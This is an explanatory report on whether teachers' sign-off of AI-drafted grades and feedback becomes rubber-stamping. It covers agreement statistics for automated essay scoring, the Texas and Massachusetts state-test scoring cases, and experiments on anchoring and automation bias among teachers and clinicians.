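# Does human sign-off on AI-generated feedback become rubber-stamping at volume?

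## What is human sign-off, and how can rubber-stamping be recognised?

Human sign-off is a person's approval of an AI output before that output takes effect or reaches its recipient. In education, the output is usually a score, a written comment or both, and the approver is a teacher, lecturer or teaching assistant. Many institutions allow AI-drafted feedback only with this approval. Sign-off becomes rubber-stamping when the reviewer approves outputs without checking them well enough to find their errors. Students cannot tell whether anyone checked a comment, and often the institution cannot either, because the system records careful and careless approvals in the same way.

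### From submission to release

The learning platform Canvas has offered an AI marking assistant since April 2026, switched off by default. The teacher opens a student's essay on the marking screen and clicks Auto-Evaluate. The software compares the essay with the teacher's rubric (a grid of criteria and performance levels) and fills in a rating and a comment for each criterion. The teacher can change a rating, edit a comment, or clear everything and start again. The teacher then clicks Submit Assessment to complete the evaluation, which the student sees with a note that it was AI-assisted.

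Instructure, which makes Canvas, tells teachers in its guide to the tool that they "must review and approve all AI-generated scores, feedback, and comments". According to the guide, the software does not verify factual claims, judge the credibility of cited sources or check the word count, so these checks happen only if the teacher does them.

Other systems arrange the same steps differently. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) describes Tutoria, a platform for marking short open answers. The teacher first tags the answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, then a language model drafts a comment, which the teacher accepts, edits or rewrites. The teacher therefore has to form some view of the answer before there is a draft to approve. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student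 Revisions*, tested FeedbackWriter with 11 teaching assistants and 354 economics students. It shows the AI's suggestions beside the essay but leaves the boxes for the final comments and scores empty, so nothing is sent unless the teaching assistant fills them in. In Canvas, a teacher can send the whole draft just by clicking Submit, so an unchanged comment is weaker evidence of a decision than it is in FeedbackWriter.

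Sign-off also differs from an appeal. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) describes courses in which students could ask for a human regrade of any answer. A regrade may well correct errors, but only after the student has received the mark, and only if the student notices the error and objects.

### The marking load of one class

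Institutions adopt AI drafts mainly because marking takes so long. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, describes an ordinary case in which 50 students each write a 1,500-word essay. An instructor who reads each essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on it must read 75,000 words and write 10,000, for one assignment in one course. In England's official survey of teachers' working lives, the *WLTL Wave 4 research report*, 38% of teachers and middle leaders said in 2025 that they spent too much time marking, down from 43% a year earlier. Across OECD countries, 40% of teachers named too much marking as a source of stress, according to the OECD's *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations* (2025).

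Besides saving time, AI can help instructors give detailed feedback to larger classes. Heinrich and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this for classes of almost 70 students, and they estimate that an instructor working alone might manage it only for a class a quarter or a third that size. In its release notice for the Canvas tool, Instructure says that large courses suffer from late feedback and uneven standards between markers.

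Copeland's figures also show that an AI tool saves more time the less the teacher checks its work. AI drafting spares the teacher from writing 10,000 words of comments, which is slower per word than reading, but the teacher still has to read the essays to tell whether the comments fit them. A teacher who checks every draft properly therefore reads about 85,000 words, including the AI's comments, compared with 10,000 for a teacher who reads only the comments.

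The drafts need checking. A team led from Cambridge tested three leading models on more than 750 psychology essays. The models gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*.

### What counts as a rubber stamp

The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruiting manager whose software sorts candidates into red, amber and green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as rubber-stamped, even though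 the manager gave other candidates a real review on the same screen. On this view, each approval is judged separately, and a conscientious teacher may well rubber-stamp some of the feedback at the bottom of a pile.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding organisations to account for their use of language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial review, which amounts to a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. In a classroom, ceremonial review could mean quickly clicking "approve" and moving on to the next student. Edutopia describes an educator who urges colleagues to read AI comments carefully instead.

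To measure rubber-stamping, institutions need to know the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers find and correct. The figure they most readily have is the acceptance rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers approve unchanged. The acceptance rate can be high whether the catch rate is high or low.

Suppose three reviewers each check the same 1,000 AI comments, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A corrects exactly those 50. Reviewer B changes nothing. Reviewer C rewords 50 sound comments, perhaps to soften the tone, and misses every error.

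| Reviewer | Comments changed | Acceptance rate | Errors corrected | Catch rate | Wrong comments sent to students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 95% | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| C | 50 | 95% | 0 | 0% | 50 |

A head of department who saw only the acceptance rates would conclude that A and C work alike and B differently, but for the students, B and C are the two that are alike. B's 100% acceptance rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would also have accepted all 1,000 comments if they had all been sound. Reviewer C is plausible too. Borchers and colleagues found that Tutoria's teachers often shortened and simplified the drafts they edited, which a teacher may do even when nothing is wrong with a comment. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the general point that a high correction rate does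 not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

If the share of drafts that are wrong is known from another source, the acceptance rate puts an upper limit on the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer corrects. Reviewers can correct only the drafts they change, so the catch rate can be no higher than the share of drafts changed divided by the share that are wrong. If 5% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer changes 1%, the catch rate is at most 20%, even if every change corrected an error. If the reviewer changes 5%, the limit is 100%, so the acceptance rate does not rule out any catch rate.

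### Anchoring and automation bias

A reviewer may miss errors because they have too little time. Two psychological explanations are also common, and writers often conflate them. Anchoring occurs when a person's judgement shifts towards a value they have been shown. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

Anchoring occurs when a teacher who would have given an essay 70 without help sees the AI's mark of 60 and settles on 65. It would still be anchoring if the 60 had come from a colleague or were the right mark. Automation bias occurs only when a machine is wrong and a person defers to it. For example, a teacher might read a counterargument in an essay's fourth paragraph but, because the system is usually right, keep the AI's comment that the essay ignores counterarguments.

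Researchers measure anchoring by the weight of advice, which is the distance the reviewer moved divided by the distance between the reviewer's own initial value and the displayed value. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignored the displayed value and 1 if they copied it. The teacher above moved 5 points out of a possible 10, so the weight was 0.5.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in the same people. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold crossed to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI figure. That was their measure of automation bias. For anchoring they modelled each final estimate as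 a mixture, and found a weight of 0.55 on the expert's own earlier figure and 0.44 on the AI's. The pull appeared whether the AI's figure was better or worse than the expert's. On average, then, the AI's figure counted for almost as much as the expert's own, yet a wrong AI figure overturned a correct judgement only occasionally. (The 7% is a share of all the judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it does not say how often experts gave in to wrong advice.)

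An experiment with teachers separates the effects differently, by changing only the label on a mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, others that an AI had. Where the work deserved 8, teachers who believed the 5 came from a colleague were still about 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average. Automation bias cannot explain that gap, because these teachers thought a person had given the mark. The AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points. Where the work deserved 2, the AI label made no detectable difference.

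Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that some authors count anchoring as part of automation bias. They also trace anchoring to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant value pulls later judgements towards it. It seems useful to keep the two separate because anchoring on an accurate score can improve a teacher's marking, whereas automation bias by definition lets an error through. The EU's AI Act warns of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

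### Four kinds of evidence

Planted errors come closest to measuring the catch rate. An experimenter puts a known mistake into an output and counts how many reviewers correct it. An institution can test its own staff the same way, and the ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. The result holds only for the kinds of error that were planted. Goulas and colleagues marked every element of the student's answer as right or wrong, so a teacher could work out the fair score by counting. A misreading buried in a long essay is harder to find. Each teacher also judged only one exercise, so the study could not test how well they would review the fortieth.

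Shifts toward a displayed AI score show influence even when nobody knows the right mark, as is usual with essays. Measuring them requires comparing reviewers' scores with either their own scores given without seeing the machine's, or the scores of a group that saw no machine score. A shift is not necessarily an error. In the pathology experiment, the experts relied heavily on the AI and became more accurate overall with its help. People also score the same work differently from one sitting to the next, so part of any individual shift may be noise. The method works far better for numbers than for written comments.

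Edit logs record real work. Tutoria's log covers 1,349 drafts and 117 teachers, some in controlled studies and some in ordinary classes, and teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Such a log shows who edits, how much, and in what way. It doesn't record which drafts were wrong, so it gives an acceptance rate but no catch rate. It also doesn't show whether teachers read the drafts they left unchanged. The ICO advises organisations to log the reasons for each override as well, which would help to distinguish Reviewer A from Reviewer C.

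Time per item is better at showing that a teacher did not check a comment than at showing that they did. At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word essay takes six minutes to read. A teacher who approves the comment 20 seconds after opening the essay has not checked it against the whole text, unless they had already read the essay. A time of ten minutes proves much less, because the teacher may have been answering email. Short times combined with an unbroken run of unchanged drafts make a stronger case for rubber-stamping than either does alone, but they do not measure how many errors got through.

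### Three aims of sign-off

Whether a sign-off has failed depends on its purpose. Most rules and experiments focus on catching errors, but teachers and institutions also want two other things from sign-off.

One purpose of human sign-off is to add what the teacher knows about the student. An engineering teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) likens the AI to a new teaching assistant that supplies a quick first pass, which the teacher reviews before making the final decision. Copeland argues that feedback is one of the main ways students get access to an instructor's expertise, and that they lose that access when the instructor barely engages with the draft feedback. A teacher who reads the comments also learns where the class is struggling.

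The other purpose of sign-off is to make someone answerable, so that a student with a grievance can go to a named person who stands behind the mark. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human should not serve "as a means to deflect accountability" for the system's decisions. Goulas and colleagues describe a related danger, that teachers who are unsure whether the final grade is really theirs may accept it passively or disengage.

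By these standards, Reviewer A may catch every error and still fall short by sending 1,000 comments that any stranger could have written. Reviewer C lets every error through, but does something valuable for the 50 students whose comments C rewords if the new wording mentions what each student struggled with last month. Even Reviewer B gives students a named person to complain to. How much this helps depends on whether B can explain the mark and has the authority and time to change it, which a catch rate or an edit log doesn't measure.

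## How accurate is machine scoring, and how do testing organisations check it?

How much a reviewer has to catch depends on how often the AI's scores are wrong. There is no general error rate, because accuracy varies with the model, its instructions and the kind of writing. Two trained people also often give the same essay different scores, so researchers measure how closely a machine's scores agree with human ones. Large testing programmes use the same measures. Texas does so on millions of answers a year, with human scorers who do not see the machine's score.

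### From word counts to language models

Automated essay scoring began in 1966 with Project Essay Grade, which predicted an essay's score from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace the field's development from there to e-rater, the scoring engine of the American testing organisation ETS, which uses a larger set of linguistic features. Such engines are trained on essays that people have already scored, to find the combination of measurable features that best reproduces those scores. They therefore tend to do well on the question they were trained on and less well on others.

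A large language model can score an essay from written instructions alone. The teacher supplies the question, the rubric and the essay, and the model returns a score and usually a comment. This suits classrooms, where nobody has a large stock of scored answers to train an engine on. Texas gathered 3,000 answers, each scored twice by people, to develop its engine (The Texas Tribune, 2024). But a teacher may well be the first person to try the model on that question, with no earlier results to show how well it does.

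### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of essays on which two raters give the same score. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by one point, although some authors also include exact matches. Neither figure distinguishes a two-point gap from a five-point gap.

Quadratic weighted kappa gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. The calculation squares the gap between the human and machine scores on each essay and averages the results. It then divides that average by the average expected if the machine's scores were shuffled at random among the essays, and subtracts the result from 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

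Suppose a teacher and two engines score the same ten essays from 1 to 5.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Engine X | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Engine Y | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Engine X matches the teacher on six essays and misses by one point on the other four. Its average squared gap is 0.4, compared with 3.2 expected by chance, so its kappa is 1 − 0.4/3.2, or 0.88. Engine Y matches on eight essays but misses the first and last by three points each. Its average squared gap is 1.8, compared with 3.4 expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.47, much lower than X's even though Y matches the teacher more often. A high kappa therefore means that large errors are rare, but there may still be many small ones.

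### What recent studies found

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025 that compared language models with human raters. Most of the agreement figures, whether kappas or correlations, fell between 0.30 and 0.80. Li and colleagues give no average because the studies used different measures and some reported only their best result. The kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.97, partly because of differences in the prompts. In one study, ChatGPT's kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.53 when the researchers added sample essays of varying quality to the prompt.

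Most of these studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. The tasks are also a poor match for most coursework, because 55 of the studies used writing to assess students' command of a language and only seven used it to assess their knowledge of a subject.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on three datasets totalling almost 40,000 essays. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a kappa of 0.60 when it gave each essay a single overall score from 1 to 6. It matched the human score exactly on 47% of essays, and its scores averaged only 0.05 points below the human ones. It did much worse when it had to score several qualities separately. On grammar, scored from 1 to 5, it marked about a point lower than human scorers, with a kappa of only about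 0.2.

Sign-off is a poor way to correct such a consistent bias. Kucia and colleagues found that five human-marked essays were usually enough to detect the harshness on grammar, after which an institution could correct every score by the same amount. In another dataset, the model's scores for content were within 0.2 points of the human average, but kappa was only about 0.4 because the model scored some essays too high and others too low. Adjusting every score by the same amount can't fix those errors, so someone has to look at the individual essays.

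Kucia and colleagues left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude, so their figures probably understate what the best current tools can do. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) included some OpenAI models, including the small GPT-5 mini, and used them without special training, as most teachers would. Agreement with human graders was still fairly weak. The models tended to give short, underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did, and long essays with minor language errors lower scores.

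Essays that received more praise in the comments Mathew and colleagues collected tended to get higher marks. This consistency could mislead a reviewer, because a comment that fits its score seems to support it, but both may rest on the same misreading of the essay.

Agreement was much closer in a small test of an AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task without further instruction. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 grade the handwritten midterm exams of 60 computer graphics students in Saudi Arabia. The grading took about 45 minutes. On 20 papers that AlGhamdi had already marked, the AI's totals had a correlation of 0.97 with AlGhamdi's and differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. AlGhamdi also judged 92.8% of the AI's explanations of lost marks to be accurate.

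Accuracy varied a good deal within the exam. The AI and AlGhamdi agreed on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers. On two questions that asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about screen refresh rates, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.26 and 0.15. The AI tended to give marks for correct definitions that did not address the advice.

The overall figures somewhat overstate the agreement because AlGhamdi calculated them after re-examining the disagreements and changing 18 of the 440 individual marks. Seven of the changes overrode the AI. Eight others raised the human mark to match the AI's, so the comparison also exposed human errors. With 20 papers and one human grader, the study cannot show how the AI would compare with a second lecturer.

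### Errors at grade boundaries

A correlation shows whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. If a machine gave every paper five marks more than the human marker did, the correlation would still be a perfect 1, but some failing students would pass. In AlGhamdi's exam the AI was on average 0.68 marks too generous, which the correlation of 0.97 does not reflect. Kappa does fall when one marker is consistently more generous, but not by much when the marks are widely spread. A rough calculation from AlGhamdi's published averages puts kappa for the exam totals at about 0.94, compared with about 0.97 if there were no bias.

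The average also hides differences between papers. AlGhamdi calculated that for about 95% of papers the AI's total should be between 0.66 marks below the human total and 2.01 marks above it. An AI total of 11 could therefore correspond to a human mark anywhere from 9 to 11.7. The pass mark was 10, so any AI total between about 9.3 and 12 leaves it uncertain whether the student passed. If the AI's totals follow a bell curve with the average and spread that AlGhamdi reports, about a third of the class falls in that range, and nearly two thirds fall either there or in the similar ranges around the boundaries for a B (14) and an A (17).

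AlGhamdi had anticipated the problem and instructed the AI to flag any paper within two marks of a boundary. Mainly because of that rule, 46 of the 60 papers carried at least one flag, so about three quarters needed a closer look even with a correlation of 0.97. Boundaries may also help explain why the models in the Cambridge test so often chose a different degree class from the human markers, since a difference of one or two marks can move an essay into another class.

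### Combining people and machines

In some tests the machine only checks a human rater. The human score counts, and a second person reads the essay if the machine's score differs by more than a set amount. Other tests average the human and machine scores and bring in another person when the gap is too wide. ETS has paired e-rater with human raters on its GRE and TOEFL tests. In the cheapest arrangement, used in Texas and Massachusetts, the machine scores most answers alone and people score a selection.

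The amount of human work left depends largely on how far apart two scores must be to trigger another reading. On the Texas essays, the engine's 0-to-6 score for ideas differed from the human score in 41% to 51% of cases, depending on the school grade, and by two points or more in 7% to 13%. Sending every disagreement to another reader would therefore create roughly four to six times as many extra readings as allowing a one-point gap.

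Testing organisations can also have people score the answers for which the machine's score is likely to be least reliable. AlGhamdi summarises a study by Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), who used GPT-5 to grade a calculus exam at ETH Zürich. The AI's marks accounted for 85% of the variation in the human marks. When a strict filter kept only the AI's most dependable marks, the figure rose to 95%, but people then had to grade about 70% of the items.

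All these comparisons assume that the human rater has not seen the machine's score. If two raters work separately and both give an essay 4, each score is some evidence that the other is right. A teacher who approves a 4 shown on screen provides less evidence, because the machine's score may have influenced the teacher, or the teacher may not have read the essay. A 90% acceptance rate in a classroom tool is therefore not comparable with 90% exact agreement in a state test.

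### Texas: districts asked for rescoring

Texas began using a scoring engine in December 2023 for written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR. The engine scores every English-language answer first, then people score at least a quarter of them and the human score is used, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The Texas Tribune reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

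The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the results for 9.7 million answers in the reading tests. The engine supplied 71.8% of the final scores. Three kinds of answer went to people:

- a random sample of about 10%, to monitor the engine;
- answers with unusual features, such as many words that were absent from the engine's training material;
- answers for which the engine's score had a low estimated chance of matching a human one.

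The agency withheld the engine's score from the human scorers to keep the two independent. Every essay that goes to people gets two readers, and an expert steps in if their scores on either part of the rubric are more than one point apart. A quarter of the short answers that go to people get a second reader, and an expert steps in if the two readers' scores differ at all. A difference between the engine's score and a person's does not prompt a further review of that student's response, because the human score replaces the engine's.

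In the random sample, the engine's kappa on essays ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, well above the agency's minimum of 0.70. Exact agreement was only 49% to 61%, partly because essay scores are the sum of two readings, which leaves more room for small differences. Human readers also differed, with two readers giving the same score on a part of the rubric in 60% to 74% of cases. On short answers, the engine matched the human score slightly more often than two people matched each other (87% against 85%). Cambium Assessment, which evaluated the engine for the agency, also built it.

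Sending doubtful answers to people seems to have worked reasonably well. Exact agreement between engine and human fell to between 27% and 50% on the essays with low estimated reliability, so these did need a human reader. They were harder for people too, and the two human readers disagreed more often than usual. Human scoring achieved very little for the roughly 65,000 answers that the engine had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary. On every question, expert readers gave zero to at least 97% of them, and the agency suggests that it may not need to send these answers to people.

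About 10% of essays received an automatic zero, for example because they had eight words or fewer or mostly copied the reading passage. Such essays do not go to human scorers, even for the random check. Most of the zeros were presumably deserved, but a wrong one would probably be discovered only if someone at the school questioned it.

Texas school districts can request a human rescore for a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. Requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). In 2026 the rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Of the scores they raised, 58% had originally come from the engine and 42% from people.

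These figures do not show that the engine is less accurate than people. If it still supplies about 70% of all final scores, its share of the raised scores is lower than that. But the comparison does not show that the engine is as accurate as people either, because districts choose which answers to send back and people score the harder answers in the first place. Districts have good reason to pick answers that look marked too low, and some of those scores will go up on any second reading, whether the engine or a person gave the first score. In Dallas, about a third of several thousand rescored tests went up. According to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, a judge wrote about the Dallas results that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

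Even so, the requests led to thousands of score changes that the state's daily monitoring had not prompted. Monitoring is meant to show whether the engine is accurate on average. If the engine's score had differed from a human reader's by two or more points on only 5% of the roughly 2.3 million essays it scored alone in 2024, more than 110,000 students would have been affected. The engine would still have passed every statistical test the agency set.

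Texas also raised the scores of about 27,200 students in September 2026 after a separate annual review, in which subject experts rescored very short typed answers such as a number or a phrase. The agency said its engine had scored none of these answers (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*), so the changes do not count as errors by the engine.

### Massachusetts: a teacher noticed

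In 2025 an AI system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS) because of a temporary technical fault. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, describes how the fault was discovered. In mid-July a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays and told the principal and district leaders. A district official then reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a zero out of seven, and the official gave it a six.

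As a check, the state already had people score 10% of the essays as well. If that sample was random, about 140 of its 75,000 essays would have had faulty scores. Even if all 140 were clear disagreements, exact agreement would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is hard to see in a daily average. The faulty scores would also have been hard to pick out individually. If the Massachusetts engine differs from people by two points or more as often as the Texas engine does on essays, the sample would contain more than 5,000 ordinary disagreements that large.

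Unlike the official scorers, the teacher knew the students. A zero for a child who writes well looks wrong at once to someone who has read that child's work all year. The state relies on this knowledge to some extent, since it sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems before the scores become final. After Lowell reported the problem, the testing contractor, Cognia, traced the fault and had the affected essays rescored. The errors affected an average of about ten essays in each of 145 districts, and the news report mentions no other district that had reported a problem.

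## How far does a displayed score pull the reviewer's own?

Unlike the human scorers in Texas, a teacher who reviews AI marks in a tool such as Canvas sees the machine's rating first. In most experiments that put teachers, pathologists, radiologists or paid online workers in this position, people stayed close to the displayed answer even when it was wrong. The main exception is a large study in which radiologists gave an accurate AI too little weight.

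### Greek teachers and a mark of five

In the Greek experiment, teachers reviewed an exercise in their own subject that already carried a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from a colleague or an AI. Each exercise had five answers, labelled as correct or incorrect. The displayed mark was too harsh when four answers were correct, since the fair mark was then 8, and too lenient when only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. Goulas and colleagues recruited the teachers through school email lists, regional boards and professional forums.

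Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, in either direction. The displayed mark was always three points off, so dividing the average distance by three gives a rough estimate of the share of the error that remained after review.

| Displayed mark | Fair mark | Supposed source | Average distance from fair mark | Share of the 3-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
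| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | AI | 1.58 | 53% |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | AI | 1.81 | 60% |

Roughly half or more of the error remained in every group, although the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

The AI label had a much smaller effect. Goulas and colleagues report that it widened the gap for harsh marks by 22%, but the two averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their age, subject, county and leniency on a practice exercise. The estimated effect of the label is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). For lenient marks the estimate is −0.11 points, but the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the label could matter as much for lenient marks as for harsh ones,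 in either direction.

Lenient errors left larger gaps than harsh ones under both labels. Correcting a lenient mark meant lowering a student from 5 to 2 out of 10, and many teachers may be reluctant to give anyone a 2. Some teachers hinted at this reluctance in comments at the end of the survey, giving illness, learning difficulties and trouble at home as reasons to mark generously. One asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year.

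If teachers would have given the weak exercise a 3 or a 4 anyway, the displayed 5 did not cause all of the gap. The experiment cannot show whether they would have, because no group of teachers marked the same exercise without seeing a mark. When teachers marked the practice exercises unaided, their marks averaged about 6.6 with a standard deviation of more than two points. This suggests that such a group would not have agreed on the fair mark, although some of the spread arose because different subjects had different exercises.

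The measure also counts overcorrection as error. A teacher who raised the harsh 5 to a 10 was two points off, the same as one who raised it to 6. When Goulas and colleagues dropped the marks that overshot the fair one, the effect of the AI label remained, but the percentages in the table may still include some overcorrection.

An average distance of 1.4 points from the full 8 could mean that 46% of the teachers kept the 5 and the rest gave 8, or that every teacher moved to about 6.6. The acceptance rate would be 46% in the first case and zero in the second, yet the students would have lost the same number of marks in total. A log of overrides therefore has to record how far each mark moved, though even that doesn't show whether the change was large enough.

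In some ways the experiment made review easier than usual, because the teachers had no deadline and only one exercise to check. But no real student's mark depended on the result, and half of the teachers finished the 21-question survey in about seven minutes or less. Goulas and colleagues think the ambiguity and fatigue of real marking could make teachers either rely more on the AI or think more independently.

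The AI label still affected teachers who were familiar with technology. For harsh marks, the label widened the gap by 0.49 points among teachers who rated their own technological skills highly, by 0.46 among those under 51 and by 0.53 among those who taught humanities. Among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. Goulas and colleagues point out that the differences between these groups are also uncertain.

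Their explanation of the label's effect is less convincing. They attribute most of the effect to teachers believing the AI was a capable marker, but they also report that the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, for both harsh and lenient marks. The teachers gave these ratings after entering their marks, so some may have rated the source to fit a decision they had already made.

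### The weight of advice

Researchers who have a person's judgement from before and after the machine's answer appeared can measure the pull directly. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

Even a moderate weight on the AI's mark can change a result. Suppose the pass mark is 10 out of 20, and a lecturer would give an exam 9 but the AI gives it 12. With a weight of 0.5, the lecturer settles on 10.5, and the student passes instead of failing.

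The final mark can also be written as a weighted average:

final mark = (1 − weight) × initial mark + weight × displayed mark

In this form, researchers can estimate the weight from many judgements at once, which helps because single values can be erratic. A lecturer who starts at 60, sees 61 and settles on 63 has a weight of 3, and one who moves away from the displayed mark has a negative weight. If the initial and displayed marks are the same, the weight is undefined.

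The Greek teachers gave no initial mark, so the 46% in the table is a weight of advice only if they would have given exactly 8 without the displayed score. If they would have averaged 7 and the displayed 5 brought them down to 6.6, the weight would be 20%.

Earlier research collected by Rosbach and colleagues found that people move, on average, about 30% of the way towards advice they receive. The figure was about 45% in one set of experiments with advice from algorithms, and about 54% for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help.

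Whether a weight of 0.5 is too high depends on how accurate the advice is. Suppose a lecturer's marks and an AI's marks are both right on average, and their errors are independent. If their typical errors are equally large, a weight of 0.5 on the AI's mark is ideal and reduces the lecturer's typical error by about 30%. If the AI's typical error is twice the lecturer's, the ideal weight is only 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 makes the lecturer's typical error about 12% larger than it would be without the AI. If the AI's typical error is half the lecturer's, the ideal weight is 0.8, so 0.5 is too low.

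### Pathologists with ten seconds

The pathology experiment does have before-and-after judgements and known right answers. Overall, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 in the experts' final judgements. Rosbach and colleagues also tested whether time pressure increased that weight by putting a ten-second countdown on half of the images. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the experts' own earlier estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

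Wrong AI figures overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 judgements in each condition. In those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts followed the AI across the clinical threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common genetic test, they ended up on the wrong side in 38 of 67 cases. An AI could likewise bring a teacher's marks closer to the right ones on average, yet move more students to the wrong side of a pass mark than to the right side.

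Experts with more years in the job relied on the AI less, and those who had felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on it slightly less. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a teacher's confidence in a mark they have just approved may partly reflect the AI's influence.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown on a single image is not much like working through a large volume of work, and earlier studies of time pressure have mixed results. In one study they describe, which is closer to teaching, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' performance with help from an AI. People under time pressure stayed closer to the AI's prediction, while those who knew more about the task found it easier to depart from that prediction.

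### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The largest effects come from an experiment on breast screening. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

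| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. The inexperienced ones had particular trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They overrode about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, though they may have changed other wrong suggestions to another wrong category. A supervisor who saw only that these inexperienced radiologists disagreed with the AI at least one time in five might well think they were reviewing independently.

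Experience made the most difference when the suggestion was too alarming. Inexperienced radiologists followed such suggestions significantly more than the other two groups did.

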